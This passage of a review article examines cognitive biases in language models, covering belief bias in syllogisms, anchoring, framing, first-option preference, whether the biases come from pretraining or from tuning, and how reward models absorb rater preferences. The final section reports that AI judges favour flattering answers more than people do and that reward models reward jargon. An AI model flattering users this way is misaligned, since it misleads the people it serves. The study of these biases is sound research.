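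The researchers therefore chose the steering direction separately for each argument. They compared the model's activations on that argument with its activations on training arguments whose validity they knew, took the majority label among the most similar ones, and steered the model towards that answer. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%, and the content effect fell from 17.5 points to 4. So the model's activations contained information about validity that it was not fully using. But much of the improvement came from the labelled examples, because the method in effect trains a classifier and makes the model follow it.

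The fixed direction also affected other abilities. On a different deduction test, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 62% to 52%, while two other models improved slightly.

A more reliable solution is to check the logic with a separate program. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help convert each syllogism to its form, then looked the form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. Their system got a perfect score on one part of a 2026 competition on content effects. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), translated the arguments into formulas and passed them to an automatic theorem prover. Such systems can still mistranslate arguments, and they work only for arguments that fit the formal language.

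### What remains when the answer is right

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step, without editing their activations, reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. The validity and plausibility directions remained about as similar as before, and each could still reverse the model's judgement of the other property, so overlapping directions are not enough to produce biased answers.

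The researchers don't explain why chain of thought reduces the effect of believability, but their plots suggest a reason. With chain of thought, the activations for the two verdicts were further apart, with fewer borderline cases. Suppose a model answers "valid" whenever some internal score is above zero, and an unbelievable conclusion lowers the score by 1. A valid argument that would otherwise score 0.5 is then judged invalid, while one that would score 4 is still judged valid. Written reasoning may raise the score because the final answer only has to repeat a conclusion the model has already written down. If so, believability still affects the score, and it could change the verdict when an argument is hard or the reasoning is short. Researchers could test this by cutting the reasoning off at different points and asking for a verdict.

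The reasoning can also be biased. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote apparently logical steps towards whichever answer was believable, for example by treating the fact that birds are not cows as settling a question of logic. Similarly, the students in 1983 who rejected valid but unbelievable conclusions tended to mention irrelevant information when they explained their answers, while those who accepted them tended to mention the premises.

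A model's immediate answer and its chain of thought resemble human intuition and deliberation in their effects, since people who take longer and models that write more both tend to reason better. But a model uses the same network for both. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a single network can produce both biased and logical answers depending on the context, so the human pattern need not require two separate systems either. Researchers could compare models and people more strictly by looking for a conflict between belief and logic within a single immediate answer.

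### Competing answers from layer to layer

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for such conflicts in 18 language models. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's last step, the one that turns activations into word probabilities, to every earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer they computed

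lead = log P(correct answer) − log P(competing answer)

Some questions had an obvious but wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. On these questions, OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the larger city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. GPT-2 favoured the larger city throughout, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout.

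The researchers summarised each answer with two measures, "change of mind" and "time to decision". Suppose the correct answer's lead over the wrong one is −1, −3, 1 and 2 across the four layers of a network. The change of mind is 3, the wrong answer's largest lead before the correct answer overtakes it. The time to decision is layer 3, because the correct answer stays ahead from there on. For questions about capitals and unusual animals, such as whales, both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer.

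The researchers used syllogisms from Lampinen and colleagues. When belief and logic conflicted, the models settled on the correct answer in a later layer, but they showed no larger switch from a competing answer to the correct one. The delay is itself ambiguous, because a model that never favours the correct answer is scored as deciding at the last layer, so a higher average could reflect more wrong answers. There is decent evidence that models first favour a competing answer on some factual questions, but not that they start from belief and then correct themselves with logic.

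### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced a simple syllogism through GPT-2 Medium with activation patching. The prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters as the terms. The model reached C in four steps:

1. Early attention heads favour B, because "B" followed "A are" earlier in the prompt.
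2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

Here the model does start with a wrong answer and then correct it, but the error comes from repeating the prompt. Belief can't be the cause, because the letters have no meaning. A wrong answer in the early layers is therefore not, by itself, evidence of anything like human intuition.

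To test how belief affects the model's reasoning, the researchers replaced the letters with words. They kept the heads in the circuit and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages. The circuit recovered much of the model's performance with true premises, but not with false ones such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the circuit hurt performance in both cases, so the model still relied on it with false premises but also used other heads.

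Kim and colleagues then changed only the first term, such as "pilots", which shouldn't affect whether the answer is "blond" or "people". On average, the change didn't affect the correct answer's lead when the terms were letters, but it reduced the lead by 0.66 when they were words, although that effect varied widely between examples. They conclude that knowledge of the world contaminates the reasoning circuit through additional attention heads. GPT-2 wasn't trained on human ratings, so the contamination must have come from pretraining.

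### Copied mistakes or a useful shortcut

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways pretraining could produce a content effect. Models may copy the bad inferences people make in writing, or they may learn to rely on believability because most of the text they learn to predict is believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation. Most valid arguments in text also have true premises, so the training data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions, and a model may come to associate validity with truth.

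A model could learn this shortcut from text in which nobody misjudges an argument. Imagine 100 arguments, each with a correct verdict on whether it is valid:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 76 | 4 |
| Invalid | 12 | 8 |

Of the 88 arguments with true conclusions, 76 (86%) are valid, compared with only four of the 12 (33%) with false conclusions. A network that cannot yet follow the logic will therefore predict which arguments are valid more accurately if it relies on whether the conclusion is true.

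The shortcut seems a more likely explanation than copying. If models use it, they should have particular trouble with valid arguments for false conclusions, which are the rarest kind in this example. Seven of the ten newer models were least accurate on those arguments, whereas the 1983 students were least accurate on invalid arguments for believable conclusions. Models may also have few wrong verdicts to copy, since much of the writing that calls syllogisms valid or invalid presumably comes from logic textbooks. But people often publish bad arguments for things they believe, and a model could learn from these without seeing a verdict. People and models also tend to fail on the same syllogisms, which fits copying, though some syllogisms may be harder for any reasoner.

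Experiments on the training data could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train small models from scratch on computer-generated arguments with correct verdicts and mostly true conclusions, much as Salvatore and colleagues used random lists of nouns to study memory. If these models showed a content effect, human mistakes would not be necessary to produce it. Adding more valid arguments for false conclusions should then shrink the effect. To test for copying, researchers could follow Nadkarni and colleagues' procedure, correcting documents in which people make bad inferences and repeating part of a larger model's training. If the shortcut is the whole explanation, those corrections should make little difference as long as the mix of true and false conclusions stays the same.

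## Anchoring and other judgement errors, and the training stage they come from

Some judgement errors come from details that should make no difference, such as a number from a roulette wheel or the choice between the words "survival" and "mortality". Psychologists have documented dozens of these errors in people, and researchers have turned many of the experiments into prompts for language models. Some have also retrained models to find out which training stage the errors come from.

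### Anchoring and framing

In a classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations countries were African. Those who had first seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who had first seen 10. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the experiment with six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. One prompt states that a roulette wheel landed on 10, asks whether the percentage is larger or smaller than 10, then asks for a best guess. The other prompt is the same, but with 65 in place of 10.

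Instead of collecting single answers, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability p_i that a model gave to each answer i from 0% to 100%, and took the average:

estimate = Σ i × p_i

anchoring effect = estimate after 65 − estimate after 10

Descriptions of the original experiment may have been in the models' training data, so Valencia-Clavijo also asked about other groups of countries, such as French-speaking ones, and used other pairs of numbers, such as 20 and 75. The estimates were usually higher after the higher number, but the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

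A model could get this result by repeating numbers from the prompt. Suppose its average estimate is 40% without an anchor, and it repeats the anchor 30% of the time. Its average is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31% after the low anchor and 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 65 = 47.5% after the high one, even though most of its answers ignored the anchor. The full set of probabilities can help separate repetition from a more human-like effect, because repetition would put a spike at exactly 10% or 65%, while a more human-like effect would shift the whole range of answers.

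Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability, by removing parts of the prompt in every possible combination and averaging how much the probability changed when the anchor was put back. The anchor did not always contribute more in models whose estimates moved towards it. This method can identify which parts of a prompt affect the answer, but not how the network processes them.

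Larger studies usually compare a control prompt with a treatment prompt that adds the source of the bias. In an example from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a manager is allocating testing equipment. The control prompt asks what percentage to allocate. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the treatment answer minus the control answer, divided by the larger of the two:

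score = (treatment − control) / max(treatment, control)

If a model answers 50% in the control and 70% in the treatment, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. For biases that lower people's answers, researchers reverse the sign, so a positive score always means that the model's answer moved in the same direction as people's. Because the change is divided by the treatment answer, a rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.5 but a rise from 60% to 70% scores only 0.14. The anchor here may also be a legitimate hint, unlike a number from a roulette wheel, because someone who asks whether you will allocate more than 74% presumably thinks 74% is plausible.

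Framing is a change of wording that leaves the facts the same. For example, one prompt might describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate, and another might describe it as having a 10% mortality rate. A model that recommends the operation only in the first case is inconsistent, whatever the right decision is. When the answer is a choice rather than a number, Itzhak and colleagues count how often the model picks the option that the bias favours. If it does so in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts, the score is the difference, 0.20.

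### Human-like preferences, more accurate beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models, 100 times each. Ten questions test beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is now due to land tails. The other six test preferences. One of these has two parts:

- You have been given $1,000. Would you rather have another $500 for certain, or a 50% chance of another $1,000?
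- You have been given $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000?

In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same every time, while Llama 3 70B always took the safe option. These are the results for the four most advanced models, counting a question when more than half of the answers were of the type shown:

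| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Compared with their predecessors, these models were 27 percentage points more likely to give the human-like answer on preferences and 41 points more likely to give the rational answer on beliefs. Larger models were also more rational about beliefs than smaller ones from the same generation. The larger models were less rational about preferences, but the rise in human-like answers on preferences was not statistically significant. The size comparison is shaky for OpenAI's models because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model and GPT-4o does slightly better on a broad test of knowledge.

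Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. Their experiment can't test the first idea, because all twelve models had been trained on human ratings. The difference between preferences and beliefs could also come from the questions. Any training that rewards right answers should help with belief questions, but preference questions usually have no right answer. Someone who avoids gambles with unknown odds violates expected utility theory, the researchers' standard, but isn't getting a fact wrong.

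Another possibility is that the models' training data included descriptions of the experiments. Textbooks explain the correct answer to the belief questions, but for the preference questions they mostly describe what people choose. A model that repeated this material would give rational answers about beliefs and humanlike answers about preferences. One of the team's other experiments makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Six of the models were given a graph of a fluctuating quantity and had to forecast its next values, which could not have come from a textbook. The smaller models, like people, predicted that high or low values would last longer than they really do, and the larger ones made more accurate forecasts.

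The four models differed widely on the anchoring question. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave answers that the researchers classed as rational, Llama 3 70B always gave human-like ones, and Claude 3 Opus gave human-like ones 57% of the time. The question came from Tversky and Kahneman's original work, so the differences may partly reflect knowledge. A model that has learned how many African countries there are doesn't need to guess, with or without an anchor. The allocation question is a better test in this respect because it has no factual answer to recall.

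Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 percentage points for preferences and 3 for beliefs. When the researchers also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors, the share of rational answers on questions related to those findings was 29 points lower than with the investor instruction alone. Yechiam and Tarabeih had found something similar when they showed models an abstract about loss aversion. Describing a bias seems to lead models to reproduce it, even when the prompt also asks for rational choices.

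All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. If beliefs have kept improving with each generation, current models should make fewer errors on the belief questions. Any change in their preferences is harder to predict.

### What a negative shift means in CogBias

*CogBias* sorts biases into four families and tests each with a different existing dataset. Its judgement family includes anchoring. The information-processing questions ask which of two AI answers is better, and then ask again with the answers in the opposite order. The social questions describe people from different groups without giving enough information to answer, so the right response is that the answer cannot be determined. The response questions are opinion polls, which show whether a model favours whichever option comes first. These are the results:

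| Family and measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement: average change in the answer, in points | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing: picked the first answer in both orders | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social: answered correctly | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response: chose the first option | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The judgement figures are raw changes from control to treatment on a scale from 0% to 100%, averaged over 30 types of bias. A minus sign means that the added text lowered the answers on average. It doesn't mean that the models were less biased than people or biased in the opposite direction, because some human biases raise an answer and others lower it. For example, if a high anchor raises one answer by 10 points and bad news lowers another by 20, both changes are in the human direction, but their average is −5. Testing whether the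 models were human-like would require reversing the sign for some biases before averaging, as the bias score does.

Some of the changes may not be errors. In one item, the model estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The treatment version adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and gained 25% in market share. That is relevant evidence, so a sensible manager would probably raise the estimate a little.

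In the information-processing test, GPT-4o-mini's 30% is close to chance, since a model that chose at random would pick the first answer in both orders 25% of the time. The figures for Llama and Qwen are much higher and are good evidence of a preference for the first position.

### Choosing the first option

The clearest result in CogBias is that all three models favored the first option in opinion polls. The options appeared in shuffled order, and a model with no position preference would have chosen the first one 36.8% of the time. The three models chose it more than twice as often. A company that used such a model to simulate a survey could change the results by changing the order of the answers.

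*CogBias* reports that this bias is easy to reduce with a prompt. Its measure of position independence rose by 40.5 percentage points when the prompt included a note that the options were in random order. The measure is

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share choosing the first option − 0.5|

The formula is flawed because it gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that still favours the first option, choosing it 50% of the time when chance would be 36.8%. A model that chose it at the chance rate would score only 0.74. Even so, the improvement is large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

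CogBias attributes this preference to training on human ratings and says it has no direct human counterpart, but both claims are doubtful. The poll questions come from a dataset that Tjuatja and colleagues built to test for biases known from human surveys, including the effect of the order of the options. In explaining its probing experiment, CogBias itself cites the human tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes first. Itzhak and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-3 almost always chose the *last* option when comparing products, whatever the options were. A model can therefore strongly prefer a position before it is trained on ratings, although post-training may still determine which position.

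### A probe that may be reading the instruction

*CogBias* next trained probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen. In the first attempt, the control prompts, unlike the biased ones, included an instruction to think carefully. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers, where a network has done almost no processing. The researchers correctly concluded that the probes were only detecting the instruction.

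CogBias then added an instruction of the same length to both sets of prompts. For the first-option bias, one version read "items listed first often feel more prominent and may deserve closer consideration", and the other read "presentation order does not reliably indicate option quality". The new probes were right 97.8% of the time, averaged over layers, models and families. The paper takes this as evidence that the biases correspond to directions in the activations.

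But one prompt still recommends a shortcut and the other warns against it, and the probe is trained to detect which one the model was given. The training labels don't depend on whether the model's answer was biased. The probe could therefore succeed even if neither instruction affected the model's answers and all of them were correct.

The layer-by-layer results support the same conclusion. For the judgement family, the probes averaged 99.8% accuracy over all 80 layers. The shortfalls from 100% add up to only about 14 points, so the probe at every layer, including the earliest, must have been right at least 85% of the time. The researchers themselves argued, about their first attempt, that high accuracy in the earliest layers is a sign that a probe is detecting the wording.

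A better test would keep the prompt fixed. Researchers could give a model many anchoring questions and train a probe to predict on which ones its answer moves towards the anchor. They could also check whether the existing probes respond to a recommendation or warning about something unrelated, such as a recipe. If they do, the direction would represent "the prompt recommends this".

### Steering no better than random

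CogBias then steered the models by subtracting the difference-of-means direction for the two sets of prompts, after rescaling it to length 1. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. The researchers also steered with 100 random directions, which worked about as well. At a strength of 1.5, the judgement direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and the random directions lowered it by an average of 0.111. None of the eight comparisons, one for each family in each model, showed a significant difference, and the random directions did better in three.

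This is strong evidence that the improvement did not depend on finding a direction for bias. Almost any sufficiently large disturbance will make a model's choices more erratic, and a model that chose the first option 79% of the time will then choose it less often. CogBias considers this explanation but argues that its own directions capture something about bias, because they had a small average advantage. That advantage could easily be due to chance, since none of the comparisons showed a significant difference.

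The size of the reduction is also misleading when placed next to the results on the models' other abilities. The 26% to 32% came from strengths of up to 3. To see what steering does to general ability, the researchers ran 25 other tests, mostly at much lower strengths. They used 0.1 for Llama throughout and 0.1 for Qwen's social and response directions, but 2.2 for Qwen's judgement direction and 1.8 for its information-processing one. The table gives the reduction in bias at these strengths and the average change on the 25 tests:

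| Direction | Llama: bias | Llama: other tests | Qwen: bias | Qwen: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −6.2% | +0.1 points | −13.5% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | −4.7% | +0.3 points | −12.8% | −10.8 points |
| Social | −8.7% | −0.9 points | −14.3% | −0.3 points |
| Response | −7.1% | 0.0 points | −15.1% | −1.1 points |

Llama kept its abilities when steering reduced its bias by 5% to 9%, but not when steering reduced it by 26% to 32%. In Qwen, steering against judgement biases did severe damage, and accuracy on one set of medical questions fell by about 50 points. Losses that large would make the method impractical even if it did work by removing the bias.

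So CogBias provides more evidence about how these models behave than about what happens inside them. Training experiments provide better evidence about where the biases come from.

### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions. They tested belief bias and two errors of choice.

The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a sure thing. In the control prompt, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment prompt, both chances are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Multiplying both chances by the same number should not change which option is better, but many people switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain.

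The decoy effect occurs when a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look better. For example, a shopper may be undecided between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third phone that is worse than the expensive one and costs more can tip the choice towards the expensive one, although nobody would buy the third. The researchers ran one version in which the decoy should help the cheaper product and another in which it should help the more expensive one. These are some of the scores, with positive numbers for the human direction:

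| Model | Certainty | Decoy for cheaper product | Decoy for expensive product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.67 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

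Most scores rose after tuning, and the certainty effect rose in every model family, though not significantly in T5. The rise from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 may come from training on human ratings, which OpenAI added for the second model, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed. In the T5 and Mistral comparisons, instruction tuning is the only known difference, so they are better evidence of its effect.

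Flan-T5 had one clearly negative score, −0.18, when the decoy should have helped the more expensive product. The model already chose that product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it more popular. Sometimes the model chose the decoy, which was worse and cost more. People rarely do that, so instruction tuning did not make the model more like people in every respect.

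### Swapping the instruction data

If tuned models are more biased, the instruction data might seem to be the source. Three of the same researchers tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, with two models whose training data are public:

1. Take the base models OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.
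2. Tune each base model on its own instruction data three times. Change only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and the starting values of some of the numbers that training adjusts.
3. Swap the data, so that OLMo learns from Flan and T5 learns from Tulu-2, again with three seeds each.
4. Measure 32 biases in every model, which gives each one a list of 32 scores.
5. Group the models by base model and then by instruction data, and check which grouping puts similar lists together.

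If the instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on Flan should resemble one another whichever base model they started from. If pretraining caused them, all versions of OLMo should resemble one another whichever data they were tuned on.

The repeated runs in step 2 show how much chance can affect a model's measured bias. Three copies of OLMo, trained on the same data with different random seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who trained only one copy could have reported a bias in either direction. Averages over the three seeds were more reliable, but they correlated only moderately with the original tuned models' results (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

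The comparison in step 5 favoured pretraining. The table gives the average distance between models' lists of scores:

| Grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random labels | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with different base models were about 12% further apart than models with the same one. Models with different instruction data were about 4% further apart than models with the same data, which was not significant. An algorithm sorted the models into two groups using more detailed scores and no labels, and the groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

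Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, but the groups overlap a lot. On a standard measure of separation, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are completely distinct, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data 0.028. With the more detailed scores, both groupings were significant, with separations of 0.066 and 0.034. The word "planted" in the paper's title is a bit strong for differences this small.

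Individual biases also followed different patterns. These are averages over three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Anchoring and framing depended mostly on the base model. Loss aversion depended on the instruction data, appearing after training on Tulu-2 but not on Flan. With 32 biases and only three seeds, a few such patterns will arise by chance, but the loss aversion scores are a reason not to assume every bias has the same origin.

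### How both findings can be true

The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. The earlier study compared how strong the biases were before and after instruction tuning, and found that tuning strengthened them. The later one examined what determines the pattern of biases among models that had all been tuned, and found that pretraining matters more than tuning.

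Suppose two base models both score close to zero on anchoring and framing. After tuning on either dataset, the first scores 0.4 on anchoring and 0.1 on framing, and the second scores 0.1 on anchoring and 0.4 on framing. Tuning strengthened both biases in both models, but the base model determined which one grew more.

Tuning could have this effect by teaching a model to answer questions. A bias score compares a model's choices in two situations, so a model that always chooses the last option may score about zero even if its other tendencies are strong. Once its choice depends on what the options contain, those tendencies can affect it. Random or mechanical answers may similarly have hidden racial associations in Sun and colleagues' base models.

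Itzhak and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They gave the base version of Mistral a few examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to show it the format. Its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's 0.29. The base model apparently had the tendency before tuning and only needed examples of how to answer. However, the same method had little effect on the other base models. Either they needed more help with the format or tuning added to the tendency.

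Tuning doesn't always strengthen human-like biases either. The original OLMo's score on the certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13 after tuning, so it became slightly less attracted to the certain option. The later study assumes that each base model has hidden biases that tuning brings out, but it measured only the models' answers. Researchers could look for these hidden biases by finding a direction for, say, the certainty effect in a tuned model and testing whether steering along it changes the base model's choices. They would also need to steer along random directions as a control.

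### What "from pretraining" leaves open

The tuning method may have favoured the conclusion. To save computing time, the researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained a smaller set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter training presumably leaves a model closer to its base. The original Flan-T5, which had the full training, scored 0.44 on framing, compared with 0.11 for the lighter version. The higher score is similar to OLMo's scores, so the difference between base models on framing may disappear with full training.

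The researchers partly answered this objection by testing six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These also grouped by base model more than by instruction data. But all the models in the study have 7 to 11 billion parameters and are several generations old. Today's assistants are much larger and go through far more post-training, including training on ratings, which this experiment did not vary, so post-training could well influence them more.

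An effect attributed to pretraining could come from a model's architecture as well as its training text. OLMo and T5 were trained on different documents, but they also have different architectures. OLMo processes text only from left to right, unlike T5's encoder. This difference affected the results of Salvatore and colleagues' memory experiments, and it might also affect how much weight a model gives to a number early in a prompt. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different texts, which is expensive.

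Even if the text is responsible, the models may not have copied human errors from it, because some of their biases are not human errors. People tend to overvalue things they own (the endowment effect), but all four sets of retrained models averaged below zero on this bias. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 averaged −0.55, although the original tuned OLMo scored about zero.

Anchoring could come from accurate text in the same way as belief bias could. When a writer asks whether more than 70% of members voted, the true figure is usually near 70%, because people rarely ask about numbers that are far off. A network that learns to predict the next number will do better if it stays close to numbers it has just seen. It could then also stay close to a number from a roulette wheel, which is unrelated to the answer. Researchers could test this by training small models on two sets of computer-generated questions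 with correct answers, one set per model. The number in the question would usually be close to the answer in the first set and random in the second. If only the first set produced anchoring, that would show that a model can acquire the bias without training on bad human estimates.

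## Human raters' preferences in reward models

The swapped-data experiment did not vary training on human ratings, in which a reward model's scores guide the assistant. Other studies have compared reward models' scores with people's choices, which can help show whether a bias came from the raters.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last step, which produces word probabilities, with one that produces a single score. They then train it on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

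P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap brings it closer to 0% or 100%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that matches a given preference:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

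Next, developers train the assistant to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant originally wrote long and short answers equally often. With β = 1, it would now write long ones 60% of the time, just as often as the raters chose them. With β = 0.1, long answers would become nearly 60 times as likely as short ones and make up about 98% of the total.

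The reward model in this example predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the later training. Real training usually stops before it reaches this result, and two answers are rarely equally good. If the shorter answer's content earned it an extra 0.41 points, the longer answer would have no advantage.

### Where reward models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of chatbots' answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models scored both versions, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

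The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from these reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

In the new pairs, the models preferred the list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people largely share the preference for lists. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

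A reward model can prefer a feature at a high rate without exaggerating raters' preference for it. If raters choose jargon 54.4% of the time, a model that predicts them perfectly will give jargon a slightly higher score, and so will prefer it in every pair that differs in nothing else. The better evidence is that the correlation between having more of a feature and being the preferred answer, averaged over the five features, was negative for people (−0.12) and positive for a reward model (+0.36).

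A reward model could learn a bias toward jargon from the choices of raters who don't have that bias. People liked jargon less in the new pairs than raters had in the training data, perhaps because in ordinary answers it often comes with expertise. Raters may have been choosing answers for their expertise, while the reward model learned to score jargon highly.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human raters partly caused it, because they were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

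The results of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that AI judges now favor flattery more than people do. The study used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic than its users want.

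This result doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because the flattery in the new test was blatant. One rewritten answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praises the user's "insightful question". People may find that irritating and still prefer an answer that quietly agrees with them.

### What the raters chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the comparisons themselves:

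1. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these differences using 32 features, with about four active for each pair.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs where it is strongly active, then check the description on 300 other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

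They applied this method to seven datasets. These are some of the results:

| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers | refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold | +19% |
| HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
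| PRISM, conversations about values | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Community Alignment, also about values | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |

These groups of raters have different preferences. LMArena users voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF raters preferred them for violent or illegal requests. Reddit and LMArena users favored answers with flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF raters disfavored them. Preferences also varied within Community Alignment, where most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn a compromise that doesn't match any group's preferences.

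A feature can predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. Movva and colleagues looked at examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

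The refusal result has stronger support because the researchers retrained the model on changed labels. A reward model trained on the original LMArena votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. This shows that a preference in the ratings caused the reward model's behaviour, much as removing newspaper articles showed where a bias in word vectors came from.

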